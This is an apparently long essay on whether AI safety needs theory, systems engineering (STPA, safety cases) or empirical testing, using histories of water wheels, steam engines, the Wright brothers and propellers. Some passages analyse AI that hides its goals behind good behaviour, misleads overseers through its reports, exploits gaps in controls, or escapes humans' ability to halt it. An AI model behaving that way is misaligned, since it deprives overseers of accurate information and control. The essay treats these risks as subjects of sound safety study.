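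Even a mature learning mechanics might not be the theory Byrnes wants. Simon and colleagues aim for accurate predictions of average behaviour rather than guarantees about the worst case, which safety often depends on. They also say that their theory is too low-level to deal with meaning by itself, comparing it to physics and the study of an AI's goals to psychology. So far, the theory's practical successes have mostly helped developers train capable models more cheaply.

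### Can behaviour reveal an AI's goals?

Researchers in agent foundations start by asking what it means for a system to have goals and beliefs. One of their better results shows how to infer an agent's beliefs from its choices. In Levine's example, an agent picks one of two treatments and scores a point if the patient recovers. A hidden factor determines which treatment works, and the experimenter varies the probability of that factor to find the point at which the agent switches. Suppose treatment A can work only when the factor is present and B only when it is absent, and the agent switches to A once the probability passes 40%. At 40%, the agent must rate the two treatments equally, so 0.4 times A's success rate equals 0.6 times B's. The agent is acting as if A, where it can work, succeeds one and a half times as often as B does where B can work.

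Richens and Everitt proved that repeating this trick recovers an approximate causal model of the relevant environment from almost any agent that copes well with such changes. But the theorem assumes that the experimenter knows the agent's goal and can query the agent without limit. It also covers only decisions that don't alter the environment.

Without further assumptions, nobody can infer both an agent's goals and its beliefs from its behaviour alone, because many combinations of goals and beliefs produce the same behaviour. An AI that behaves well may want to help people, or it may want something else and believe that behaving well is the way to get it. This is the best argument for going beyond behavioural tests, because it doesn't depend on any forecast about superintelligence.

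The alternative is to look inside the model, but people might not recognise what they find there. John Wentworth and his colleague Lorell have worked out conditions under which two models that make the same predictions must have concepts that translate into each other. No one has yet shown that large AI models meet these conditions.

Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect theorists to solve in the next decade, and none is about what an AI wants. People who think a theory of motives has to come first therefore have reason to want AI development to slow down or stop. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction*, Soares calls for an international ban on research towards superintelligence.

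## The case that safety depends on the whole system and its institutions

A machine can fail even when engineers understand every part of it. In December 1999, NASA's Mars Polar Lander had to slow its descent with rocket engines and shut them off as soon as sensors in its legs detected the landing. Engineers knew that the sensors also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, but nobody wrote this into the software's requirements, perhaps because the software didn't need to read the sensors that early. The programmers made it read them early anyway, to even out the load on the processor. The software registered the false signal as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground.

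The lander sent back no data from its descent, so this is only the most likely explanation. Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe the case in *STPA Handbook* and point out that no component failed. The sensors behaved as expected, the software met its requirements and the engines responded to commands.

The crash is a problem for both other views. More tests of the sensors would have confirmed what people already knew about them. A test of the legs and software together would probably have exposed the problem, but someone would first have had to realize that they could interact. A theory of the software would have added nothing, because its programmers could already read every line of it, which nobody can do with a language model. People who hold the third view expect many AI accidents to be like this crash.

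### Losses, hazards and controls

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor of aerospace engineering who has worked on several major accident inquiries, treats safety as a problem of control. In her account, an accident happens when nothing enforces the limits on how a system may behave. The controllers can be programs, operators, managers or regulators. Each acts on a model of what it controls, and that model may be wrong. The lander's software registered the craft as on the ground while it was still in the air. Managers make a similar mistake when they use records of ordinary workplace injuries to judge whether the plant itself is safe. Leveson gave this example after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, in testimony published by the MIT Energy Initiative as *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*.

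Her method for finding such problems before an accident is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It could be applied, for example, to a company that lets an AI agent search its files and answer customers' emails.

The analysts begin with the losses, meaning whatever the people affected would find unacceptable. Here, the company loses confidential information. Next they name the hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough, such as confidential information sitting in an email addressed to a customer. A mistake by the model is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself. Analysts leave causes until later because starting with one makes it easy to overlook the rest. They then turn the hazard into a requirement that emails to customers must not contain confidential information.

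Then they draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. In this company, a manager decides which folders the agent can open. The agent searches them and drafts replies. An employee reads each draft before releasing it.

Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a control can be unsafe, and the analysts go through them for every control. For the employee's hold on outgoing email, they might find these:

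| How the control is unsafe | Example |
| --- | --- |
| It is missing when needed | Replies to follow-up questions go out without a hold |
| It does harm when applied | The employee holds an urgent warning about a faulty product |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The hold takes effect after the email has left |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The employee releases a batch at five o'clock, half of it unread |

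The faulty product is a hazard that was missing from the list. When analysts find such a hazard, they add it.

Finally, they work out why each unsafe action might happen. Suppose a customer asks the price of a spare part, and the agent quotes a confidential discount that the company gave to someone else. This can happen even when every person and component meets their specification. The manager had given the agent access to the folder containing the discount so that it could also help the sales staff. The search tool found a relevant file, and the agent copied the figure correctly. The employee checked the draft for errors and rudeness, as instructed, but the draft didn't show where the price came from.

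The company could show the employee the source of every figure. Leveson would prefer a design in which the hazard can't arise, for example by giving the agent that writes to customers no access to confidential files. She uses the example of refrigerators to show that this needn't be expensive. Children were suffocating inside discarded ones, and American manufacturers insisted they couldn't afford safer latches. After a 1956 law forced them to act, they switched to magnetic latches, which a child could push open from inside and which turned out to be cheaper and more reliable.

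Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, applied STPA to an agent that resolves calendar clashes. In their example, the agent moves a work meeting because of the user's medical appointment, then mentions the appointment in its email to a colleague. They propose checks outside the model, where the agent can't bypass them. The checks would block some uses of its tools, require or permit others, and ask the user about doubtful ones. In a simplified mathematical model, an automatic search through sequences of steps quickly found leaks without the checks and found none with them. This is encouraging, but the agent had only three tools. Doshi and colleagues concede that the safety requirements for a general-purpose agent are hard even to state precisely.

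### What benchmark scores leave out

*Unsafe at any AUC*, published in July 2026, applies this way of thinking to the AI industry. Its title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about dangerous cars, replacing speed with AUC, a common measure of model performance. The paper's main claim is that benchmark scores for safety, fairness or alignment describe a component. Good scores are necessary, but they can't establish that the system around the model is safe. The agent that leaked the discount could have had a perfect score for honesty, because it only answered a question truthfully.

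One of the paper's real examples is a model that American healthcare providers used to decide which patients needed extra care. It used patients' past medical costs to estimate how ill they were. Less had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs, even though its developers had specifically worried about bias. Testing how well it predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

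Most of the paper's lessons from past disasters are about organisations that misjudge risks, reward the wrong things, rush, suppress bad news and blame operators for design flaws. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a test showing that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank, and responded by changing an assumption in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank collapsed. Better tests don't help an organisation that changes the model when it dislikes the result, or one that won't wait for answers. Comet airliners returned to service in 1954 before the cause of a fatal crash was known, and a second fatal crash followed.

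Institutions can also make a dangerous technology much safer. Leveson testified that the US Navy used to lose a submarine every two or three years, and had lost none since it set up a safety programme called SUBSAFE in 1963. In fact it lost the *Scorpion* in 1968, but *Unsafe at any AUC* reports that the Navy had cut safety work from that submarine's overhaul to get it back to sea sooner, so the exception supports her argument.

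The paper's closest model for AI is how large technology companies keep their websites running. Managers agree in advance how much failure they will accept, and if a service fails more than that, new features have to wait. Managers can overrule the limit, but this is deliberately made difficult. The system works partly because a company loses money when its site is down. Where safety conflicts with the company's interests, according to the paper, pressure will probably have to come from outside, such as from regulators.

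OpenAI's experience with its long-running model fits this view fairly well, because the company's caution, rather than its evaluations, limited the damage.

*Unsafe at any AUC* is less convincing when it rejects questions about risk "from AI" itself as a distraction from the harms of real systems. An agent that finds gaps in its owners' controls is also part of a real system, and other researchers have used Leveson's methods to study that danger. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) examined how staff at a generic AI company that uses its own coding agents might become unable to check, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm.

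Working from public documents, Carlucci and colleagues found four jobs with no named owner, including assessing catastrophic risks and deciding when to pause a system. Someone had the authority to expand a model's use, but the documents named nobody who could restrict it. Reviewers checked code changes one at a time, so they might not notice many small changes adding up to weaker protection. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may well have people in these jobs whom they haven't named publicly. Still, nobody would have discovered these possible gaps by evaluating a model.

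### Hazards nobody has named

An obvious objection is that analysts can only control the hazards they have thought of. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) points out that people have mostly used STPA on technologies where they agree about what is unsafe. Everyone agrees that an aeroplane shouldn't crash, but people disagree about what an AI model should refuse to discuss. Carlucci and colleagues add that different analysts working from the same documents would plausibly list different hazards.

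Leveson's supporters can reply that the analysts don't have to foresee the causes. "The engines stop while the lander is above the ground" could have gone on the list before anyone knew about the leg sensors, and the later steps are meant to find how it might happen. According to Leveson and Thomas, comparisons show that STPA finds everything older methods find and more, at lower cost. They are promoting the method, so that claim calls for some skepticism, but the reply is still a good one. It works less well for the AI that Steven Byrnes imagines founding and running a company, because nobody can list in advance the states such a business might get into.

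The method also assumes that people understand their controls. Training is one of the main controls on an AI model, and OpenAI's goblins show how poorly developers can predict its effects. People also rely on an agent's own reports for much of what they know about its actions. If the agent deliberately misleads them, they will act on a false picture of what it is doing.

STPA addresses this by planning for the worst case. Analysts don't assume that a command will be obeyed or that a safeguard will work, so they can treat the model as a part that might do anything and limit what it can reach. This is sensible for today's agents, but every limit makes an agent less useful, and companies have a strong incentive to remove limits. An agent able to run a business would need access to most of it, and its owners would then want to know what it is trying to do. The third view therefore still leaves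 a need for the theory that Byrnes wants.

The sociologist Charles Perrow worried that every added safeguard makes a system more complex and creates new ways for it to fail. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, an aircraft battery that its manufacturer expected to vent once in ten million flight hours malfunctioned twice within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system for clearing smoke from a battery fault, but the fault also cut off that system's power. Leveson responds that a safeguard helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep the two consistent. Removing the hazard is better still, because it makes the system both safer and simpler.

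### The safety case

Someone still has to decide whether a system is safe enough to use. In many British industries, the operator presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, after the 1957 reactor fire at Windscale, and the practice spread further after an explosion at a chemical factory and a fire on an oil platform.

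Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, illustrates a safety case with an insulin pump. The main claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The writer has to specify the pump, define routine use, and explain "adequately", which here means that every risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The writer then splits the main claim into one claim for each hazard: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. Those claims are split further until every branch ends in evidence, such as a test result. A critic can then challenge a particular step rather than the general impression that the pump is safe.

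AI researchers took up safety cases in earnest in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) concluded that developers could already write rudimentary ones, but would probably need research breakthroughs to write them for future systems, whose workings are opaque and whose uses are open-ended. The UK's AI Security Institute has since drafted templates, including one for arguing that a model cannot help with serious cyberattacks. Companies have begun to publish documents with a similar purpose. In a 2026 risk report, for example, Anthropic weighs what its models can do against its safeguards.

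*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI safety cases leave out much of what made the method useful. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and update it until the system is retired. AI researchers mostly write about the decision to release a finished model, and argue that the model is safe because tests haven't found anything wrong. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not just because they didn't crash in tests.

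Even traditional safety cases can go badly wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, had missed the main dangers and was "essentially a 'paperwork' exercise". Leveson cites the Nimrod as evidence against the whole approach. People who set out to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and she says there is surprisingly little evidence that requiring safety cases works.

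Hawkins draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same review, because Haddon-Cave also concluded that a competent safety case would have saved the aircraft. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins deny that engineers always write safety cases at the end of development, but accept that the bias Leveson describes is a real risk. To counter it, Hawkins would have writers look for reasons each claim might be false before going on to the next, and then have independent reviewers do the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a procedure for outside review of the company's risk reports. But reviewers who see the argument only after a model is finished can do little about its design, and they can't stop its release unless someone has given them that power.

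## Did practice come before theory in steam power and flight?

Practice broadly came before theory in steam engines and aeroplanes. But the inventors knew more science than this suggests, and some of the Wright brothers' worst trouble came from bad data rather than bad theory. The water wheel is a better example of careful tests proving more accurate than a respected theory.

### A wheel that did twice what was possible

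A stream turns an undershot wheel by pushing on its floats, while the weight of water poured into buckets near the top turns an overshot wheel. Two leading writers of the early eighteenth century disagreed about which was better. Bernard Forest de Bélidor tried to prove that water would do six times as much work on an undershot wheel as on an overshot one. John Desaguliers reported from experience that a good overshot mill ground the same corn with a tenth of the water an undershot mill needed. The engineer John Smeaton pointed out in *An Experimental Examination of the Quantity and Proportion of Mechanic Power* (1776) that their estimates differed by a factor of sixty.

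There was an accepted limit for the undershot wheel, which the French mathematician Antoine Parent had worked out. If the water moves at speed v and the floats at speed u, Parent took the push on the floats to be proportional to (v − u)². The work done each second is the push times the speed of the floats, so it is proportional to

u(v − u)²

Parent concluded that an undershot wheel produces the most power when it moves at a third of the water's speed, and that even a perfect wheel could use only 4/27 of the water's power, or about 15%. Desaguliers and Colin Maclaurin, one of the best mathematicians in Britain, repeated the result.

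Smeaton's *An Experimental Enquiry concerning the Natural Powers of Water and Wind* (1759) describes his experiments with a model water wheel. The wheel he built was about two feet across and lifted weights by winding up a cord. To find how fast the water was moving when it struck the wheel, he let a falling weight help turn the wheel, and adjusted the weight until the wheel turned equally fast with the water on or off. The rim was then moving at the speed of the water. Next he tested different loads. With 4 pounds in the scale, the wheel made 45 turns a minute, with 8 pounds it made 30, and with 11 pounds about 16. Of these loads, 8 pounds was best because it gave the highest product of load and speed.

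In 27 sets of experiments, the undershot wheel usually turned about 30% of the water's power into lifting, twice Parent's maximum. An overshot wheel of the same size averaged about two thirds. Smeaton attributed the difference to water losing part of its power when it strikes something and splashes, but not when it sits in a bucket.

Parent's algebra was correct, but the theorists applied it to mills that didn't meet its assumptions. It describes a wheel in an open river, where water can escape round the floats. Smeaton's floats fitted a narrow channel, so the water couldn't get past without carrying the wheel along. The push is then proportional to the difference between the water's speed and the wheel's, rather than to the square of that difference. The wheel's best speed is therefore half the water's speed, and it can collect at most half the water's power. Smeaton arrived at both figures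 from his experiments.

Parent's theory was no better for windmills. The angle that he and later mathematicians recommended for flat sails gave the worst result of any arrangement Smeaton tried. Millwrights already used an angle that gave about 45% more work.

Smeaton had finished most of his model experiments by 1753, but he waited until 1759 to present them so that he could first try his conclusions on real mills. By 1776 he had directed the construction of many more mills, and he reported that they performed as he had calculated.

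### Engines before thermodynamics

Thomas Newcomen built his first successful steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, and a jet of cold water condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum. The atmosphere then pushed the piston down. The atmosphere presses on a piston 21 inches across with a force of about 5,000 pounds.

When Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, nobody had a theory of heat engines, but people did have a science of air pressure. Evangelista Torricelli had explained in the 1640s why air can hold up a column of mercury. Otto von Guericke had then shown that the atmosphere could drive a piston into an emptied cylinder while a team of men pulled against it, and by 1690 Denis Papin had moved a small piston by condensing steam beneath it. It isn't clear how much of this Newcomen knew, but he would have had little reason to build his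 engine if he had thought a vacuum was impossible, as many learned people had a century earlier. The steam engine is therefore a poor example of invention without science, even though the theory of how efficient it could be came later.

Newcomen's engine wasted much of its coal because each stroke cooled the cylinder, which the next charge of steam had to reheat. Engineers measured an engine's efficiency by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot per bushel of coal. Smeaton made a small engine and varied its parts one at a time. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) reports that he built a full-sized engine in 1772 with a duty of 9.45 million, nearly double that of earlier engines.

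James Watt then did better with a new design, patented in 1769, that condensed the steam in a separate vessel so the cylinder could stay hot. Smeaton was interested in reports of it but not quite convinced, so he tested two of Watt's engines in about 1778. William Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (1844) records that Smeaton found duties of about 18 million and concluded that Watt's engines did twice as well as his own.

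Historians dispute whether science helped Watt. He was an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, where the chemist Joseph Black had discovered latent heat, the heat that water absorbs when it boils without getting any hotter. Turning a pound of boiling water into steam takes more than five times as much heat as bringing it to the boil from freezing, which is why wasting steam wastes so much fuel. Some of Watt's contemporaries thought that Black's discovery had led him to the condenser. Watt denied this. He said he had found the effect in his own experiments and Black had explained it to him, but he also credited Black with teaching him how to reason and experiment. If Watt was right, he owed more to scientific method than to any particular theory.

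In *Technological Breakthroughs, Energy, and Efficiency*, Baracca (2023) argues that technical innovation in this period came before science and prepared the way for it. He traces a line from Smeaton's work on the efficiency of water wheels, through Lazare Carnot, who extended it to machines in general, to Lazare's son Sadi. Sadi published the first theory of heat engines in 1824, when steam engines had already been pumping out mines for over a century.

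### What Cornish mine owners learned by comparing engines

Cornwall had copper and tin but no coal, which came by sea from Wales and was expensive. For years its mine owners paid Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton a third of the value of the coal the pair's engines saved. Watt's patent also let the partners block improvements by local engineers. When the patent expired in 1800, the payments stopped, and the owners neglected their engines for a decade.

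In 1811 a group of mine managers appointed one of their number, Joel Lean, to publish a monthly report on the engines. *Lean's Engine Reporter* gave each engine's duty and details of its design and operation. Lean counted the strokes with a device kept in a locked box, according to *Joel Lean* in Grace's Guide. The locked box made it harder for an engineer to overstate his engine's performance.

Rivals in Cornish mining had two reasons to publish this information. In *Data for engineering design*, Nuvolari explains that investors often held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the district. The mines also hired engineers for one job at a time, and a good figure in the *Reporter* helped an engineer get the next one.

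| Engines | Average duty (millions) | Best duty (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fifteen at Newcastle, 1769 | 5.6 | |
| Seventeen of Watt's type in Cornwall, 1793 | 19.6 | |
| Cornwall, about 1821 | 28 | 47 |
| Cornwall, by 1844 | over 50 | over 100 |

These figures come from Pole, who found it hard to say who had made which improvement between 1821 and 1844. Engineers raised the steam pressure and shut off the steam earlier in the stroke, so that its expansion did the rest of the work. They also enlarged the boilers, reduced friction in the pumps and took great care not to lose heat. Together, these small changes roughly doubled the duty.

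The *Reporter* probably caused some, but not all, of the rise in duty. Richard Trevithick put up his first high-pressure engine of the Cornish type at about the time the reports began, and he didn't patent it. Mining was also growing quickly, which gave engineers many chances to try new designs. Nobody can say how much the duty would have risen without the reports. But Nuvolari notes that manufacturers in the north of England, who had no such system, mostly kept to Watt's low-pressure design until at least the late 1840s.

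The best theory available was wrong, so it was no help. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer used caloric theory, which held that heat is a weightless fluid, to calculate that no steam engine could have a duty above 44 million. Cornish engineers were already reporting more than that. Palmer didn't doubt their sincerity, but he thought their figures must be wrong because they were "surpassing the limits Nature has assigned steam to perform". The locked counters and published tables were better evidence than his calculation.

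Thermodynamics eventually supplied a real limit. The largest fraction of heat that any engine can turn into work is

1 − T₂/T₁

where T₁ is the temperature at which the engine takes in heat and T₂ the temperature at which it gives heat up, both measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C, the limit is 16%. With steam at 150°C, it is 26%. This explains why high-pressure steam, which is hotter, had been worth the trouble. An engine with a duty of 100 million was using roughly a tenth of the energy in its coal. The *Reporter* could show an engineer that this was the best engine in Cornwall, but not how much better an engine could be or whether steam was the best thing to put in it. After about 1846 the Cornish engineers' gains diminished, though a decline in local mining may also have contributed.

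### The Wrights and the number 0.005

Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, made many successful glider flights before he died in a crash in 1896. He left a table showing how much lift a curved wing produced at different angles to the wind. Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, used his table to design their first gliders. They had some reason to trust it, because Octave Chanute, an engineer who encouraged them, had tested Lilienthal's figures on models and reported close agreement in *Octave Chanute to Wilber Wright* (1900).

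For their 1901 glider, the Wright brothers copied the curvature that Lilienthal had tested and, as a precaution, enlarged the wings from 165 to 308 square feet, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Wright Story*. NASA's *1901 bicycle tests* reports that the glider produced only a third of the lift they had predicted.

The prediction came from an equation that NASA gives as

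L = k × V² × A × c

L is the lift in pounds, V the speed of the air in miles per hour and A the area of the wing in square feet. The lift coefficient c depends on the wing's shape and angle, and came from Lilienthal's table. The number k is the force in pounds on a flat plate of one square foot facing a wind of one mile per hour. Its accepted value was 0.005. People called it Smeaton's coefficient, although the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Smeaton's Coefficient* explains that others had derived it from the data and ideas in his 1759 paper.

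The Wrights came to prefer 0.0033, which is close to the modern value of 0.00326. For the 1901 glider in a wind of 15 miles per hour, everything in the equation except c comes to

0.005 × 15² × 308 = 347 pounds

with the old value, and

0.0033 × 15² × 308 = 229 pounds

with the new one. Since c is the same in both cases, the old value overstates the lift by about half. A glider that its designers expected to lift 250 pounds would really have lifted 165.

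That serious error explains only part of the shortfall in lift. Correcting k lowers the predicted lift to two thirds of the original figure, but the Wrights were getting only one third. This left a discrepancy of about a factor of two, and they suspected Lilienthal's table.

The Wright brothers first checked Lilienthal's table on a bicycle. They fixed a horizontal wheel in front of the handlebars and mounted a curved surface and a smaller flat plate on it, so that the wind would turn the wheel one way or the other. According to the table, the two should have balanced with the curved surface at an angle of 5°, but it took 18°. On 6 October 1901, in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wilbur wrote that he was "absolutely certain that Lilienthal's table is very seriously in error". He also reported tracing a mistake in the brothers' own calculations to the figure of 0.005. Samuel Langley, the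 US Weather Bureau and others had already published values about a third lower.

The brothers then built a better instrument and put it in a long box with a fan blowing air through it. They mounted a model wing and a flat plate on linked arms, so that the lift on the wing pulled against the pressure on the plate. The angle at which the arms settled gave the lift as a fraction of that pressure, which was the quantity in Lilienthal's table. Since the same wind acted on both surfaces, the brothers didn't need to know its speed or Smeaton's coefficient.

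Ten days after declaring Lilienthal's table badly wrong, Wright told Chanute that Lilienthal now seemed "very much nearer the truth" than they had thought, though still wrong about the coefficient. As NASA explains, the Wrights found that his figures were correct for the shape of wing he had used but couldn't be applied to a very different one. The table was sound design data with a narrow tested range, although popular accounts often say the Wrights threw it out as worthless.

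The Wright brothers then tested over 200 wing shapes briefly and 57 of them thoroughly, according to *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel*, and used the results to design their successful 1902 glider.

### Trial and error, or careful preparation?

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, uses the Wrights as an example of how to develop something dangerous. In his account, they made control the main problem and worked on it with gliders for years before adding an engine. They often flew the gliders as kites, stayed low when on board, and practised over sand. He calls their approach "empirical, trial-and-error", because no theory was good enough to guide them and they couldn't have solved control without building and testing an aircraft.

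One commenter called the last claim technically true but misleading. The Wrights had to solve most of the problem without an aeroplane, because testing one they couldn't control might have killed them. They learned from kites, birds, a wind tunnel and tests of separate parts. On this view, they relied neither on a dependable theory nor on crashing until something worked. The commenter thought alignment researchers should ask what their equivalent of a kite or a wind tunnel would be.

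The two sides mostly agree about what the brothers did, but "trial and error" can mean either launching a full-sized machine to see whether it flies or testing a piece of steel in a wind tunnel. Walter Vincenti's term for the second kind, a "vicarious trial", would have prevented some of the argument. The commenter describes 1901 better, and the letters to Chanute support that description. The letters also show how much the brothers depended on a little theory. Without an equation to predict lift, they would have known only that the 1901 glider flew about 300 feet and needed more wind than they liked. Because they had a prediction, they knew that something was wrong, roughly how wrong it was, and which numbers to check.

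Other commenters argued over whether the comparison with AI works at all. One said a closer analogy would be aeroplanes that might decide to fly safely until people had invented jet engines, and then all crash at once. Another replied that AI had so far behaved like a normal technology, and that the predicted adversarial behaviour hadn't appeared. The Wrights' history can't settle that dispute, because their wings couldn't recognise a wind-tunnel test and hide how they would behave in flight.

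### Theory takes the lead

By the end of the First World War, designers had a usable theory of wings. Ludwig Prandtl, a German engineer who became a professor at Göttingen, supplied two of its main parts.

Mathematicians had long been able to calculate the flow of an ideal fluid without friction, but in their equations a body moving steadily through such a fluid meets no resistance, which is untrue of air. Including friction everywhere made the equations too hard to solve. In 1904 Prandtl proposed that, in a fluid like air, friction matters mainly in a thin layer next to the surface, called the boundary layer. One can then use the frictionless equations outside this layer and a simplified form of the full equations within it. The idea also explains why a wing stalls when it tilts too steeply. The slow air near the surface can't keep following the curve, so the flow breaks away from the wing.

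His theory of wings, which he published in 1918 and 1919, concerns their tips. Air under a wing is at higher pressure than air above it, so it curls round the ends and leaves a trail of swirling air behind. Producing that swirl takes energy, which the aircraft experiences as drag. For the best distribution of lift along the wing, the drag coefficient from this cause is

C² / (πR)

where C is the modern lift coefficient and R is the aspect ratio, which for a rectangular wing is its span divided by its width. If one wing is twice as slender as another, it has half as much of this drag at the same lift coefficient. The Wrights had found by experiment that slender wings were better. Their 1901 glider had wings about 22 feet by 7, and their 1902 glider had wings about 32 feet by 5, which doubled the aspect ratio.

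The brothers had needed a new set of tests because a table for one shape of wing didn't apply to another. Prandtl's formula let a designer convert many such results from one shape to another by calculation. His group at Göttingen measured wings with aspect ratios from 1 to 7, and when they used the theory to convert the results to a single aspect ratio, the curves nearly coincided. Designers still used wind tunnels and collected much more data on wings and propellers, but each measurement now applied to more cases.

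Theory played a larger part in the turbojet. Propeller aircraft were improving quickly in the 1920s and 1930s, and no pilot had yet reached a speed at which they stopped being useful. However, each blade tip moves forward with the aircraft while it also goes round. A propeller 10 feet across, turning 25 times a second, has a tip speed from rotation alone of about 785 feet per second. At 250 miles per hour, which is 367 feet per second, the tip's total speed is

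√(785² + 367²) = 867 feet per second

When an airplane flies at 500 miles per hour, its propeller tips move at about 1,070 feet per second, which is faster than sound at 30,000 feet. Near the speed of sound, air piles up in front of the blade and forms shock waves, so drag rises steeply and the propeller wastes more of the engine's power. Slowing the rotation or shortening the blades helps only up to a point.

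The historian Edward Constant, in his 1980 history of the turbojet, called this kind of problem a "presumptive anomaly". It arises when science suggests that a conventional device, though still working well, will fail under some future condition, or that a radically different device would do much better. Aerodynamic theory suggested that a well-streamlined aircraft should be able to fly close to the speed of sound, where propellers would perform badly. Frank Whittle, a young officer in the Royal Air Force, patented a jet engine in 1930, and Hans von Ohain independently developed one in Germany, where the first turbojet aircraft flew in 1939. A technical study of Whittle's engine considered an aircraft flying at 500 miles an hour at 69,000 feet, where the thin air causes much less drag.

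The jet engine depended on both theory and experiment. In the 1920s, researchers ran a two-foot model propeller with its tips moving at up to 1.2 times the speed of sound, so designers had measurements as well as calculations. Whittle and von Ohain also needed a great deal of trial and error to get their engines to burn fuel steadily.

Calculations about jets were misleading too. In the early 1920s, an American government physicist calculated that a jet would use about four times as much fuel as a propeller at 250 miles per hour. The calculation was reasonable, but it covered only speeds that seemed realistic at the time. American researchers reopened the question in 1939 because propeller aircraft were approaching higher speeds. Like Parent's analysis of water wheels, the physicist's calculation was a poor guide outside the conditions he had assumed.

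### Which progress had to wait?

Engineers could often improve a working machine without an adequate theory of it. Smeaton and the Cornish engineers had many wheels or engines to compare, affordable trials, and a measure of success close to what their customers wanted. A mine owner who paid for coal wanted, more or less, high duty, meaning more work from each bushel burned. An engineer could therefore keep the changes that raised duty without knowing why they worked, and theorists who said such results were impossible were wrong.

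Engineers needed theory more when they wanted to know something they couldn't learn from their existing machines. Thermodynamics gave the upper limit on any engine's efficiency, Prandtl's formula let engineers apply measurements from one wing to another, and aerodynamics gave designers a reason to start developing a replacement for propellers before propellers had failed. Baracca dates a similar change to the second half of the nineteenth century, when scientific models began to guide radically new technologies instead of following them.

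Both sides of the argument about alignment can use this division. Developers who want a current model to misbehave less often are in roughly the position of the Cornish engineers, provided their scores measure what they care about as well as duty did for the engineers. People who expect today's methods to fail on much more capable AI are claiming a presumptive anomaly. The turbojet shows that such a claim can be right, and that it can be sensible to act on it while the old technology is still improving. But the engineers who had doubts about propellers could calculate the speed at which the trouble would begin, and they could test a blade at that speed without putting anyone in an aircraft. Nobody can yet calculate the level of capability at which alignment methods would stop working, or safely test the methods at that level.

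## Can systematic tests replace a theory? Propellers and wings

A propeller blade is a twisted wing that rotates as it moves forward, which makes the airflow over it hard to calculate. In 1916, aircraft designers needed propellers, but Prandtl had not yet published his theory of wings, and nobody could reliably calculate how a propeller would perform. William Durand and Everett Lesley, two engineers at Stanford University, set out to measure performance in a small wind tunnel on the campus. *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023) reports that they had tested 125 model propellers by 1926. They worked under a $4,000 contract with the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the US government body that later became NASA.

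### Forty-eight propellers

The propeller tests used parameter variation, which means changing the features or conditions of a device one at a time and recording the effect on its performance. Smeaton had done the same with water wheels. Durand's *Experimental Research on Air Propellers* (1917) describes the first 48 models, which differed in five features.

| Feature | Values |
| --- | --- |
| Pitch, as a fraction of the diameter | 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 |
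| Pitch along the blade | Uniform or varying |
| Average blade width, as a fraction of the radius | 0.15 or 0.20 |
| Outline of the blade | Nearly straight and parallel, or curved and tapering |
| Driving face of the blade | Flat or curved |

The pitch is how far the propeller would move in one turn if it cut through the air like a screw through wood. Three pitches and two values of each of the four other properties make 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations, and Durand and Lesley made a model of each. This gave them, for example, 24 pairs of propellers that differed only in blade width, so they could see the effect of extra width and whether it was the same for every kind of blade.

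The models were three feet across and carved by hand from sugar pine. A fan drew air past each one at a steady speed while a motor turned it at a series of rates. The experimenters recorded the wind speed, the rate of turning, the thrust, the torque (the twisting force the motor had to supply) and the air density. They also checked that the edge of the air stream wasn't affecting the results. Narrowing the stream from 5.5 feet to 5 made no noticeable difference, but narrowing it to 4 feet raised the readings by 6 or 7%.

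### One number in place of three

Designers needed to know how propellers of many sizes would perform at many speeds, not just how a three-foot propeller performed in a 40-mile-an-hour wind. Testing every combination of ten diameters, ten flying speeds and ten rates of turning would have taken a thousand tests for each blade shape.

Durand and Lesley avoided this because the three quantities matter mainly through one combination of them, the advance ratio

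V / nD

where V is the speed of the aircraft, n the number of turns per second and D the diameter. It is the distance the aircraft moves forward during one turn, measured in propeller diameters. Take an eight-foot propeller that turns 20 times a second on an aeroplane flying at 72 miles an hour, or 105.6 feet per second. The aeroplane moves 5.28 feet per turn, so the ratio is 0.66. A three-foot model in a 40-mile-an-hour wind has the same ratio when it turns about 30 times a second. If the two propellers have the same shape, the air then meets each part of the blade at the same angle in both.

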